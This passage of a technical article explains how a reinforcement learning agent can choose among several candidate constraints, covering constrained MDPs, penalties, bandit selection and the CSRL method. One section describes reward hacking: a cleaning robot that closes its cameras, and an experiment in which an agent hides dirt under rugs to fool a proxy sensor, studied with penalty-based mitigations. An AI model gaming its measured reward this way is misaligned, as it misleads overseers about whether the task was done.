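# Learning which of several candidate constraints to impose in reinforcement learning

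## Constraints in reinforcement learning and what a candidate set is

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Designers often want the agent to follow a rule while it learns. For example, a car must keep a safe distance from other vehicles, and a tutoring program should not set a problem before the pupil has mastered the skills it builds on. Mu, Theocharous and colleagues (2021) point out in *Constraint Sampling Reinforcement Learning* that most research on such rules assumes a single rule that always applies. In practice, a designer may be able to write down several versions of the rule without knowing which is right. The agent then has to learn which rule to follow as well as how to act.

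### States, actions, reward, policy and return

The standard model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. At each step, the agent takes an action $a$ in the current state $s$. It receives a numerical reward $r(s,a)$, and the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on $s$ and $a$. A policy gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of each action in each state. An episode is one run from start to finish, and the return is the total reward collected in it.

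Many texts, including *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025), shrink later rewards by a discount factor. For short episodes, the undiscounted sum of rewards is enough. Both the environment and the policy can involve chance, so the return varies between episodes, and the usual aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

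A robot might have to reach a goal by going over carpet (return 10), over tiles (return 8) or through the yard (return 5). Its only decision is which route to take, so the problem has one relevant state and three actions. Without constraints, the best policy is to always take the carpet route.

### Two ways to write a constraint

The simplest constraint is a list of what the agent may do in each state. Mu and colleagues define it as a function $C(s)$ that returns the set of allowed actions, and a policy satisfies the constraint if it never gives positive probability to an action outside that set. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from the other side, with a set $C$ of forbidden state-action pairs, and strike those out of the actions $A_s$ available in each state:

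$$A_s^C = A_s \setminus \{a \in A_s : (s,a) \in C\}.$$

Their example is a general model of cars that allows speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². A particular road has a speed limit of 100 km/h, and a particular engine cannot exceed 4 m/s². The speed limit removes states, the engine limit removes actions, and the union of the two sets is also a constraint. Sometimes these removals leave a state with no actions. If the agent knows for certain where each action leads, it must then also avoid every action that leads to that state. This can leave earlier states with no actions, so the process repeats until there is nothing more to remove.

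The other form puts a limit on accumulated cost. Each state-action pair gets a cost $c(s,a) \ge 0$ alongside its reward, and the designer sets a threshold $\kappa$. In an episode of $H$ steps the problem becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} r(s_t,a_t)\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} c(s_t,a_t)\right] \le \kappa .$$

This is the constrained Markov decision process, which Kushwaha and colleagues trace to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. It is still the working definition in current research, and *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it in this undiscounted form.

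Suppose crossing the carpet has cost 1, the other routes have cost 0, and $\kappa = 0.25$. The best policy takes the carpet in a quarter of episodes and the tiles in the rest, for an expected return of $0.25 \times 10 + 0.75 \times 8 = 8.5$. No policy that always takes the same route achieves this return within the limit. Altman showed that the best policy in such a problem may have to randomise, as it does here with only one constraint and three routes.

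A policy can satisfy a limit on expected cost and still exceed that limit in individual episodes. In the example, the robot drives over the carpet in one episode out of four on average. Each of those episodes has a cost of 1, four times the threshold, but the robot still satisfies the constraint. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes the guarantee as only statistical. It gives the example of a chemical process with a maximum temperature, where the constraint limits the average cost of overheating over many episodes but doesn't rule out overheating in any one of them. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses the same problem by adding a check on each action before the agent carries it out, with a limit that depends on how much of the cost budget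 remains.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) calls a constraint hard when the threshold $\kappa$ equals the lowest cost any course of action can have, usually zero, and soft when the threshold is higher. When $\kappa = 0$, a cost constraint can express the same restriction as a list of allowed actions. If every forbidden state-action pair has a cost of 1 and every other pair has a cost of 0, the expected total cost is zero only if the agent has no chance of ever taking a forbidden action.

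Some rules only make sense as hard ones. Kushwaha and colleagues list minimum distances between cars, altitude corridors for drones, and torque limits on robot arms, where exceeding the limit once can ruin the hardware. Hard rules usually reduce reward. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) compare seven formulations in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* and observe that those requiring safety with probability one tend to be safer but earn less reward than those requiring it on average. The robot earns 8 points under the hard rule and 8.5 under the soft one.

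A designer could use a penalty in the reward instead of a constraint, but the right penalty can be hard to choose. If the designer subtracts a penalty $\lambda$ from the return each time the robot crosses the carpet, the robot always takes the carpet when $\lambda$ is below 2 and never does when it is above 2. That threshold depends on the gap between the two best routes, which the designer may not know. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) reports this difficulty with simulated robots whose motors were to stay below 25% average torque. A penalty weight of 0.1 brought a two-legged walker down to 13.6%, well inside the limit, but the walker earned only about a quarter of the reward it earned with no penalty. The same weight left a swimming robot at 32.8%. The paper's method adjusts the weight during training according to how far the agent is from the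 limit. Average torque ended near or below 25% on all six robots, though slightly above it on three. A survey by Kushwaha and colleagues, in a version dated April 2026, says many algorithms in use adjust the penalty automatically in this way.

### Where several candidates come from

A designer often knows the general aim of a constraint but not exactly how to state it. Mu and colleagues give the example of a film recommender that should "recommend varied films". Research on users supports this advice, but an agent needs a numerical condition, such as three genres in the last five films or two in the last ten. They warn that the wrong choice can change the resulting reward considerably. For the film recommender, they wrote 12 versions of the constraint, each a condition on how many different genres the recent recommendations must contain. For a simulated algebra course, they used 13 charts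 of which problems depend on which others. The charts ranged from 8 dependencies to 100, because nobody could say in advance what level of detail suited the pupils.

A rule can also change with circumstances. Liu and colleagues give the example of the gap a driver should leave when merging onto a motorway, which is smaller in slow, dense traffic and good weather, and larger at speed in the rain. A designer who specifies one fixed distance has picked one candidate out of many, perhaps without noticing.

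Rules in ordinary language are even more open to interpretation. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) note in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* that an instruction to "minimize harm" may cover only physical injury, or emotional and reputational damage too. Each defensible reading is in effect a separate constraint. They took 56 rules adapted from the written principles that the AI company Anthropic uses for its Claude models, and asked five other language models whether responses in real conversations complied with each one. The five models disagreed in more than half of the conversations for 20 of the rules, and in more than 85% for two rules. A single dissenter was enough to count as disagreement, so these figures exaggerate how deeply the models split.

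The candidate set is the set of constraints the agent has to choose from. It can be a short list, like the 12 film rules, or a class of functions, such as every possible distance in metres.

### Four candidates for the robot

Suppose the robot has four candidate constraints and C1 is the true rule. C1 is a safety requirement, so it must hold even where breaking it would raise the return. A designer adds a policy restriction, by contrast, only because it may speed up learning.

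| Candidate | Forbids | Best route left | Return | Compared with C1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | nothing | carpet | 10 | under-inclusive |
| C1 | carpet | tiles | 8 | correct |
| C2 | carpet and tiles | yard | 5 | over-inclusive |
| C3 | carpet and yard | tiles | 8 | over-inclusive |

An over-inclusive constraint forbids behaviour that the correct one allows. C2 is over-inclusive because it closes the tiles, which lowers the robot's return by 3 points per episode. C3 is also over-inclusive, but the robot would not have taken the extra route it closes, so the return stays at 8. An under-inclusive constraint allows behaviour that the correct one forbids. C0 is under-inclusive because it leaves the carpet open, and an agent that maximises return will use it. A constraint that closed only the tiles would be both over-inclusive and under-inclusive, since it would forbid the harmless tiles and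 allow the carpet.

C2 and C3 each forbid everything C1 forbids, and more. Candidates related in this way are nested, and Mu and colleagues call the tighter of the two "more restricted". C2 and C3 are not nested with each other, because each forbids a route the other allows. The two film rules are nested because if the last five films span three genres, the last ten span at least two.

When constraints are nested, moving to a tighter one can never raise the best attainable return. That return is 10, 8 and 5 for C0, C1 and C2, and 10, 8 and 8 for C0, C1 and C3. Any policy that satisfies the tighter constraint also satisfies the looser one. Wachi and colleagues use the term "conservative approximation" for replacing a constraint with another that fewer policies satisfy. For example, a robot under C2 earns less than it could, but it never touches the carpet.

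A constraint is faulty if it forbids too much or too little. A candidate set can also be faulty. It may hold too many constraints, so that the agent needs more evidence to tell them apart, or it may be misspecified, meaning that it lacks the correct constraint. No amount of evidence will lead the agent to a rule outside the set. With only C0, C2 and C3 as candidates, for example, the robot must end up with a rule that is too loose or too tight. A set can be faulty even if the agent happens to do well with it (C3 gives the same behaviour as C1 here). A set with many bad rules does no harm by itself if the agent can discard them easily.

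Listing every possible constraint to avoid misspecification is feasible only in small problems. Three routes give $2^3 = 8$ possible sets of forbidden routes, seven of which leave the robot some way to the goal. The film simulator of Mu and colleagues has 625 states and 5 actions, which give 3,125 state-action pairs and $2^{3125}$ possible sets of forbidden pairs. Their list of 12 candidates therefore depends on a strong prior judgement about what a variety rule could look like.

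### Regret, upper confidence bounds and Bayesian updating

Three tools from statistics and learning theory recur in work on choosing between candidates.

Regret is the return lost during learning compared with always following the best available policy. If that policy earns $\mu^*$ per episode on average and the agent earns $R_i$ in episode $i$, the regret after $T$ episodes is

$$T\mu^* - \sum_{i=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}[R_i].$$

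Under C1, the best available policy goes over the tiles. A robot that spends 20 of its first 100 episodes in the yard and the other 80 on the tiles has a regret of $20 \times 3 = 60$. Regret depends only on return, so a trip over the carpet would lower regret by 2 even though it breaks the rule. An agent can therefore have low regret and still break the rule often.

An upper confidence bound is a way to decide what to try next when every trial costs something. The setting is the multi-armed bandit, named after a row of slot machines. In each round the agent picks one option, or arm, and sees the reward of that arm alone. As *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) explains, an agent that always picks the same arm never finds out whether another is better, so it has to explore. The UCB1 algorithm, which Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer published in 2002, gives each arm a score made of its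 average reward so far plus a bonus for uncertainty, and picks the highest score. In the version in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), the score of arm $a$ in round $t$ is

$$\hat\mu(a) + \sqrt{\frac{3\ln t}{2N(a)}},$$

where $\hat\mu(a)$ is the average and $N(a)$ the number of times the agent has picked the arm.

Suppose the arms are C1, C2 and C3, and returns are divided by 10 so that they lie between 0 and 1. The robot has used the arms 60, 10 and 30 times, with averages of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.8. In round 101 the scores are about 1.14, 1.33 and 1.28. The robot tries C2 again, although its average is the lowest, because ten trials are too few to rule it out. As trials accumulate, the bonus shrinks and the robot uses bad arms less and less. The total regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, which according to *Algorithms for multi-armed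 bandit problems* (2014) is the best possible rate up to a constant factor. Constraint Sampling Reinforcement Learning, the method of Mu and colleagues, applies the same idea, but each arm is a learning algorithm with its own candidate constraint.

Bayesian updating handles evidence about the rule itself. The agent starts with a prior, a probability for each candidate $C$ before it has seen anything. After it sees data $D$, Bayes' rule gives the posterior, the revised probability:

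$$P(C \mid D) \propto P(D \mid C)\,P(C).$$

$P(D \mid C)$ is the likelihood, the probability of seeing the data $D$ if $C$ were the true rule. Suppose all four candidates start at 1/4 and the robot can ask its owner, who gives the right answer nine times out of ten, independently each time. The robot asks whether it may cross the tiles and whether it may cross the yard, and the owner says "yes" both times. Both answers would be right under C0 or C1, so each of those has likelihood $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. Only one would be right under C2 or C3, so each of those has likelihood $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$. The posterior is 0.45 each for C0 and C1, and 0.05 each for C2 and C3. When the priors are equal, ranking candidates by likelihood gives the same order as ranking them by posterior, and Scobee and Sastry use this shortcut to infer constraints from demonstrations. C0 and C1 are still tied because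 the robot has not yet asked about the carpet.

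## What makes one candidate the correct one

The robot's owner can answer questions about the rule itself. But an agent often has nobody to ask and observes only the return it earns under each candidate. Whether those returns are enough to identify the correct candidate depends on why the designer wanted a constraint.

### Advice and requirements

A policy restriction is advice about where the best policy lies. A teacher who tells a tutoring program to set only problems with at most one new skill is guessing that the best teaching plan follows that rule. If the guess is right, the program learns faster because it has fewer options to try. If it's wrong, the pupils learn less and the program should drop the rule. Mu and colleagues chose the term "policy restriction" to distinguish such rules from safety constraints, and they look for the most restricted learner that can still reach the optimal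 policy. Return is a fair test of the advice because the advice was meant to help the agent earn a high return.

A safety requirement, by contrast, comes from what the owner wants. The owner may want the carpet kept clean no matter how much faster the route across it is, so a low return under that rule is not evidence that the rule is wrong.

The same list of candidates can therefore have two correct answers. If the robot's four rules are only advice, the correct one is C0, because the best policy takes the carpet and C1, C2 and C3 all forbid it. A rule that closed only the yard would be better advice, since it keeps the best route and spares the robot some trips that earn 5. If the rules are safety requirements, the correct one is C1, and closing only the yard would be a bad mistake.

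### Why return favours the looser rule

The argument that the robot can't find the safety requirement from return alone starts from the nested constraints described earlier and has three premises.

1. The policies that a tighter rule allows, $\Pi_k$, are a subset of those that a looser rule allows, $\Pi_j$.
2. The best return over a subset is never higher than the best return over the whole set. Writing $V(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$,
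$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi_k} V(\pi) \;\le\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi_j} V(\pi).$$
3. An agent that selects by long-run return ends up with the candidate whose best policy earns the most.

The agent therefore never prefers a tighter rule to a looser one. The two tie only when the tighter rule doesn't reduce the return. The robot can earn 10, 8, 5 and 8 under its four candidates, so it picks C0 and drives over the carpet.

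Candidates that aren't nested can cause the same failure. A rule that closes only the tiles leaves the carpet open, so its best return is 10, compared with 8 for C1, even though it is not looser than C1. Limits on accumulated cost have the same problem. If the owner tolerates the carpet in a fraction $\kappa$ of episodes, the best return is $8 + 2\kappa$, so an agent choosing among several values of $\kappa$ by return will always take the largest.

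An agent that inferred the constraint from its returns, instead of maximising them, would do no better. Crossing the carpet earns 10 whether or not the owner forbids it. The returns from any given choice of routes are therefore equally probable under C0, C1, C2 and C3. The four likelihoods cancel in Bayes' rule, so the posterior is the same as the prior even after a million episodes.

If the designer is sure that every candidate is at least as tight as the true requirement, the agent can safely choose the one that reduces return least. Without C0 on the list, the robot would choose C1 or C3 and stay off the carpet. But the designer would need knowledge of the requirement to rule out C0.

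The first premise is true by definition and the second by arithmetic, so anyone who objects to the argument has to dispute the third premise or the assumption that an ordinary return is the agent's only information.

### Early leads during learning

A tighter constraint can outperform looser ones for a long time, because an agent with fewer actions to explore finds a decent policy sooner. In the simulated algebra course that Mu and colleagues used in 2021, the learner under the tightest prerequisite chart converged quickly, but to a return well below the best. An agent that stopped comparing candidates early could have settled on that chart.

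The robot might get stuck on the carpet and average 4 there for its first 200 episodes. C1 would then lead with 8, and a robot that fixed its choice at episode 100 would choose the correct rule. It would do so by luck, because C1 would lead only because tiles are easier to drive on, which has nothing to do with what the owner wants. If the robot also skidded on the tiles and averaged 4 there, C2 would lead with 5. Given enough episodes, C0 overtakes all the other candidates, but the robot has to keep crossing the carpet to find this out.

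### Penalties for violations

If the designer subtracts a penalty for each violation, the return does contain information about the rule. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) gives the strongest result in favour of this approach. It considers deterministic systems in which the designer has named a set of failure states. It proves that with any large enough finite penalty, the best policy avoids failure wherever failure is avoidable and earns as much as any safe policy can. For the robot, any penalty above 2 is enough.

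But the theorem takes the set of failure states as given. A designer who doesn't know whether the owner objects to wheels on the carpet or on the tiles doesn't know which states to penalize.

Even a well-placed penalty produces the right behaviour without identifying the right rule. With a penalty of 3, the carpet nets 7, so a robot under C0, C1 or C3 takes the tiles and earns 8. If it breaks this three-way tie in favour of the tightest rule, as an agent looking for good advice would, it chooses C3. That does no harm unless somebody blocks the tiles, in which case the robot could still go through the yard under C1 but would have no route under C3.

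Choosing the size of the penalty is also difficult in practice. Massiani and colleagues note that the smallest sufficient penalty is often impossible to compute, and that a very large one can hamper exploration. According to *ROSARL* (2023), the smallest sufficient penalty depends on how much the agent's actions influence what happens next and on how large the environment is. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that an agent may accept a penalty of 100 for a collision if it expects more reward elsewhere.

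For soft constraints, there may be no penalty that works. With the carpet limited to a quarter of episodes, the robot should mix carpet and tiles, but any penalty above or below 2 makes it use only one of them. At exactly 2, every mixture of the two routes earns 8, so the penalty doesn't hold the robot to a quarter. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of a constrained problem whose best policy no weighted sum of rewards can produce. This happens because an ordinary Markov decision process always has a best policy that doesn't randomise, but a constrained one may not, as Csaba Szepesvári explains in his blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020).

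Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, trace the difficulty to an axiom of rational choice called independence. It requires that anyone who prefers A to B must still prefer A when, with some fixed probability, the same third option replaces whichever one they chose. The robot's soft constraint breaks this axiom. "Always tiles" is better than "always carpet" because always taking the carpet exceeds the limit. Suppose the robot instead goes through the yard four times in five and crosses the tiles or the carpet only in the remaining fifth. With tiles it earns 5.6 on average. With carpet it earns 6 at an expected cost of 0.2, which is within the limit of 0.25, so carpet is now better. No single reward can reproduce this reversal, because a reward that makes tiles worth more than carpet every time also makes them worth more one time in five.

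The same problem appears outside reinforcement learning. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give a simple example: minimise $\cos x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x \le \epsilon$, for some $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. Adding $c \sin x$ to the objective gives $x = \pi/2$ for every $c$ below 1, which breaks the limit, and $x = 0$ for every $c$ above 1, which is needlessly strict. No value of $c$ gives the correct answer, $x = \arcsin \epsilon$. They also describe a neural network in which at least half the parameters had to be zero. Finding a suitable penalty took seven training runs.

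Ramirez and colleagues add that stated limits make a team more accountable than penalties do, because raising a limit visibly relaxes the requirement, while a team can pass off lowering a penalty as routine tuning. They accept penalties for soft preferences and object to them only when the requirement is non-negotiable.

### Costs the agent can observe separately

In a constrained Markov decision process, the agent receives cost as a separate signal instead of as a deduction from the reward, which does allow it to identify a safety requirement. Suppose a sensor reports a cost of 1 when the robot's wheels touch carpet and 0 otherwise, and the owner allows no cost. After one trip on each route, the robot knows that the carpet is forbidden and the other two routes are not. This leaves only C1, and the robot has ruled out C0 and C3 without using return. However, it had to cross the carpet once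 to learn this, which may be acceptable for a carpet but not for a collision.

Cost signals are most useful when a designer can detect harm, for example from the torque on a robot's joints, but can't say in advance which actions cause it. The designer still has to choose what the sensor measures and set the threshold. The data can show that a policy crosses the carpet in 20% of episodes, but they can't determine whether that is too often.

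### When the measured reward is only a proxy

Sometimes a constraint lowers return because the reward is wrong. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) cites a 2016 example from Amodei and colleagues, in which a cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess could simply close its cameras. The reward the designer measures is then a proxy for the true objective. A rule against closing the cameras may lower the proxy reward while leading the robot to clean more.

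If the agent could observe the true objective, it could see from its return that this rule is good advice. But the agent observes only the proxy, and the argument from nested sets applies to the proxy as it does to any other reward. The example shows why a designer might want a rule that lowers measured return, but it gives the agent no way to find that rule.

In October 2026, Osei tested a case of this kind in a small experiment, reported in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*. The environment is a grid of 25 cells with four patches of dirt and one bin. In each 40-step episode, the agent can move, vacuum up one patch at a time and carry it to the bin, or cover a patch with a rug. The proxy reward counts the cells where a cheap sensor detects no dirt, including dirty cells covered by a rug. The true reward counts patches delivered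 to the bin.

Osei first compared two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. One covered every patch, and the other always carried dirt to the bin.

| | Final proxy reward | True reward (of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written, covers dirt | 24.0 | 0 |
| Hand-written, delivers dirt | 23.9 | 3.6 |
| Trained on the proxy alone | 23 | 0 |
| Trained with penalties | 23 | 2 |

Osei then trained two agents on a single fixed layout. The agent trained on the proxy alone covered two patches and delivered none. The other lost 2 points each time it covered a patch, and 2 more if it was still carrying dirt when the episode ended. It covered nothing and delivered two patches.

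The penalties didn't lower the trained agent's measured reward, which was 23 in both cases. Only the hand-written policies lost reward, and the loss was 0.1 points, well within the spread between layouts. So the experiment doesn't clearly demonstrate a constraint that lowers proxy reward. It does show that proxy reward can be almost useless for choosing between a rule that forbids covering and no rule, since policies that differ completely in true reward earn nearly the same proxy reward.

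The improvement from 0 to 2 can't all be credited to the penalties either. The penalised agent trained for 800 episodes, while the unpenalised agent trained for 500, and half of every training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, the program gradually overwrote those demonstrations, and the penalised agent's true reward fell back towards that of the unpenalised agent.

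Osei also proves an exact identity for this grid. Over an episode, the gain in proxy reward equals the number of patches delivered plus the number of violations:

$$\text{proxy gain} = \text{true reward} + \text{cost}.$$

Each patch that stops looking dirty adds 1 to the proxy. By the end of the episode, the agent has delivered it (true reward 1), has covered it (cost 1) or is still carrying it (cost 1). If a hard rule limited violations to $K$, the true reward would be at least the proxy gain minus $K$ in every episode. Osei didn't train an agent under such a rule.

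For the penalised agent, the identity is 3 = 2 + 1, so it ended the episode with one undelivered patch, although Osei describes its policy in the discussion as free of abandonment. For the other agent, Osei reports 2 = 0 + 2, which doesn't fit its final score of 23. Since 20 cells look clean at the start, that score means a gain of 3 rather than 2.

The identity holds because Osei knew both ways to cheat and attached a cost to each. A designer who had thought of rugs but not of dirt left in the vacuum would have left the second out of the cost signal. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the related point that deciding when to stop optimising requires a separate, protected source of evidence about the task, because true quality can start to fall while the proxy is still rising. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* instead trains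 the agent against a set of plausible proxies, each assumed to be sufficiently correlated with the true reward.

### Policy orchestration

Some systems combine return with evidence about the rule. In *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018) trained an agent to play Pac-Man under an unstated rule against eating ghosts. In the ordinary game, Pac-Man earns 200 points for eating a "scared" ghost, and ghosts are scared for a short while after he eats a special capsule.

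The agent learns two policies. The first maximises the game score. The second maximises a reward function that the agent infers, using inverse reinforcement learning, from 100 demonstrations of play that avoids eating ghosts. The demonstrations came from a program that lost 1,000 points for each ghost it ate and made a random move 3% of the time to imitate human error. Over 100 games, the first policy averaged 1,676 points. The second averaged 1,269 points and ate an average of 0.03 ghosts per game.

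A bandit algorithm, the orchestrator, then decides at every step which policy makes the next move. It takes into account how far away the nearest scared ghost is. Its feedback after each move is

$$w\left[r^C + \gamma V^C(s')\right] + (1-w)\left[r^R + \gamma V^R(s')\right].$$

Here $r^R$ is the change in game score and $r^C$ is the reward inferred from the demonstrations. $V^R(s')$ and $V^C(s')$ estimate the future rewards of each kind, starting from the next state $s'$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The user chooses the weight $w$, between 0 and 1.

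The agent ate many ghosts when $w$ was 0.215 or below and almost none when it was above 0.22. For moderate values, it played for score until a capsule made the ghosts edible, switched to the rule-abiding policy while they stayed edible, and then went back to playing for score. This is sensible because the agent can break the rule only when a ghost is edible.

However, the rule was inferred from the demonstrations before the bandit started. Mu and colleagues describe the bandit as learning whether to follow the inferred constraint, but the results suggest that the user settles this by choosing $w$. With the same demonstrations and game, lowering $w$ from 0.22 to 0.215 makes the agent break the rule instead of following it. The bandit learns when each policy is useful, given the trade-off set by $w$.

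A rough calculation shows where the jump comes from. Noothigattu and colleagues scaled the inferred reward to about the same overall size as the game's own, so eating a ghost is worth roughly −930 on the inferred scale. Counting immediate rewards only, a ghost is worth eating when $200(1-w) > 930w$, or when $w$ is below about 0.18. The observed threshold is a little higher, and the bandit's feedback also includes future rewards. If they had scaled the inferred reward to twice that size, the estimate would fall to about 0.10, so $w$ is a poor guide to how strictly the agent will keep the rule. Ramirez and colleagues made the same complaint about penalty coefficients in 2025.

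*Building Ethically Bounded AI* (2018) describes a similar system for film recommendations, in which parents give examples of films their children may watch. The designer again sets a parameter that moves the system between following only the learned constraints and following only the reward. Noothigattu and colleagues left open whether an agent could learn the weight from demonstrations.

### Which evidence can settle which question

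In the table below, a preference is a person's judgement about which of two runs is better, and an answer is a reply to a direct question about an action.

| Evidence | Is this good advice? (policy restriction) | Is this the rule? (safety requirement) |
|---|---|---|
| Return | Yes, once the agent has learned enough under each candidate | No. Where the requirement costs return, a looser rule wins |
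| Observed cost | No. Cost does not show where the highest return lies | Yes, if the signal measures the right harm and the designer has set the threshold |
| Demonstrations | Partly. A skilled demonstrator suggests good policies, which the agent can test by return | Partly. If the owner takes the tiles when the carpet pays more, the carpet is probably forbidden. The yard stays open to doubt, since it pays less anyway |
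| Preferences | Partly. They help if the person ranks runs by the same reward | Partly. Preferring tiles to carpet may mean that the carpet is forbidden, or only that the person dislikes it |
| Answers | Partly. An answer is more advice, which the agent can test by return | Yes, if the person knows the rule and the question concerns an action on which the candidates differ |

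## Choosing among candidates by the return they yield

Comparing candidate constraints by return takes many episodes, and the agent gets a low return in those that use a bad constraint. Constraint Sampling Reinforcement Learning (CSRL), which Mu and colleagues published at AAAI 2022, divides the episodes among the candidates while the agent is still learning.

CSRL treats every candidate constraint as advice, so it is unsuitable for a safety requirement such as keeping the carpet clean. If the robot's rules are instead meant only to speed up learning, and the designer has added the rule that closes only the yard, then this "yard rule" is the correct constraint.

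### Choosing a learner for each episode

CSRL sets up one base learner for each candidate. All run the same reinforcement learning algorithm, but each considers only the actions its own rule allows. The designer can include a learner with no restrictions, like C0, in case every rule turns out to be bad.

At the start of episode $h$, CSRL picks the learner $l$ with the highest score

$$\hat\mu_l + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln h}{n_l}},$$

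where $\hat\mu_l$ is the average return of the episodes that learner has controlled so far, $n_l$ is the number of those episodes, and $c$ sets the size of the bonus. The chosen learner then controls the whole episode. In their main experiments, Mu and colleagues scaled returns to lie between 0 and 1 and used $c = 1$.

This is an upper confidence bound with a slightly smaller bonus than the version of UCB1 given earlier, which can change the decision. In the earlier example, the robot had used C1, C2 and C3 for 60, 10 and 30 episodes, with averages of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.8, and under UCB1 it went back to C2. With CSRL's bonus, the scores are about 1.08, 1.18 and 1.19, so the robot uses C3.

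The score depends only on observed returns. Many learners also predict their future returns, but those predictions can be badly wrong early in training. Leaving them out lets CSRL work with a wide range of base algorithms.

Mu and colleagues acknowledge that the score isn't a true upper confidence bound. Bandit theory assumes that an arm's expected reward stays the same, whereas a learner improves with practice. They argue that the formula can work anyway, because a well-known family of planning programs uses it successfully on returns that change. However, an average over a learner's whole history is slow to reflect improvement. If C0's learner averages 4 for its first 200 episodes and 10 after that, its average takes another 400 episodes to reach 8.

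### Sharing data between learners

After each episode, CSRL gives the data to every learner, and each one trains on the steps that its own rule allows. The learners under C0, C1, C3 and the yard rule can train on a trip over the tiles, but the learner under C2 can't. This works only if the base algorithm is off-policy, meaning it can learn from actions another policy chose.

In the tutoring and Lunar Lander experiments, the learners are neural networks trained on stored past steps. When a network updates its estimate for a step, it uses the best next action among only those its rule allows. In the film experiment, all the learners share one estimated model of the rewards and transitions, and each plans within that model under its own rule. Mu and colleagues found that sharing some of the network weights between learners made the results worse.

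Sharing can rescue a slow learner. Suppose C0's learner needs 200 trips to master the carpet and averages 4 until then, while C1's learner averages 8. After scaling, the gap is 0.4. If each learner trained only on its own episodes, C0's bonus would have to make up that gap, so CSRL would pick C0 only while

$$n_{0} < \frac{\ln h}{0.4^2}.$$

That allows about 43 episodes in the first 1,000 and 86 in the first million. C0's learner would need tens of trillions of episodes to complete its 200 practice trips.

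With shared data, C0's learner finds out from C1's trips that the tiles earn 8. It starts taking the tiles too, its average rises, and CSRL picks it about as often as C1. It still has to master the carpet, but can do so on the occasional random trips that learners make to explore.

### Removing learners

An upper confidence bound never entirely stops sending the agent back to bad arms, and over a long training run those trials add up. CSRL therefore removes a learner for good when three conditions hold:

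1. Its value estimates have changed by no more than a threshold $T_l$ in each of its last $T_n$ episodes.
2. Another active learner has a higher average return.
3. A learner with a less restricted rule is still active.

Mu and colleagues used $T_l = 0.05$ and $T_n = 20$ in their main experiments and did not tune either. After each episode, CSRL checks only the learner that was just in control.

The measure of change depends on the type of learner. Let $Q_k^n(s,a)$ be learner $k$'s estimate, after its $n$th episode, of the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following its own policy. If the problem is small enough for a table of these estimates, the measure is the average absolute change over the table:

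$$\delta_k^n = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{s,a}\left|Q_k^{n}(s,a) - Q_k^{n-1}(s,a)\right|,$$

where $|\mathcal{S}|$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ are the numbers of states and actions. For neural networks, CSRL uses the prediction error over the episode instead. Let $V_k^n(s)$ be the largest of the learner's estimates $Q_k^n(s,a)$ among the actions its rule allows in state $s$. The measure is then

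$$\delta_k^n = \sum_{t}\left[r_t + V_k^n(s_{t+1}) - Q_k^n(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

Each term compares the estimate for one step with the reward that followed plus the estimate for the next state. If the network's estimates fit what happened, the sum is close to zero. But the formula as printed adds signed errors, so large positive and negative errors could cancel and make a learner look settled when it isn't. Both measures are in units of reward, so a threshold of 0.05 is stricter where rewards are large.

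CSRL removes a learner only if a less restricted one stays active, so no removal can rule out the best policy. The looser rule allows every policy that the removed rule allows, and if CSRL later removes the looser learner too, a still looser one must remain. C0 always stays, because no candidate is looser. Without this requirement, CSRL might drop both C0 and the yard rule while their learners were still struggling on the carpet, and the robot would have to settle for the tiles.

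The same requirement limits which candidates CSRL can remove. If C2 and C3 were the only candidates, neither would be looser than the other, so CSRL would keep both however poorly C2 performed.

CSRL can still remove the wrong learner, because averages are noisy and settled estimates suggest but don't prove that learning has finished. Suppose the learner under the yard rule has settled on taking the carpet, but CSRL removes it because a few early mishaps keep its average just below C0's. The robot can still take the carpet under C0, so its final return is no lower. But C0's learner keeps making exploratory trips through the yard, which the yard rule would have prevented. In a larger problem, this delay could be serious. If CSRL removed every useful restriction, the agent would have to finish learning without advice, helped only by the shared data.

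### What Theorem 1 guarantees

Mu and colleagues prove that this procedure eventually favours a good learner. Let $\mu^*$ be the highest return that any of the learners reaches in the long run, and let $\pi^*$ be the policy that earns it. An optimal learner is one whose rule allows $\pi^*$. Theorem 1 makes two assumptions about convergence:

- The parameters of every learner converge, so each one settles on a policy.
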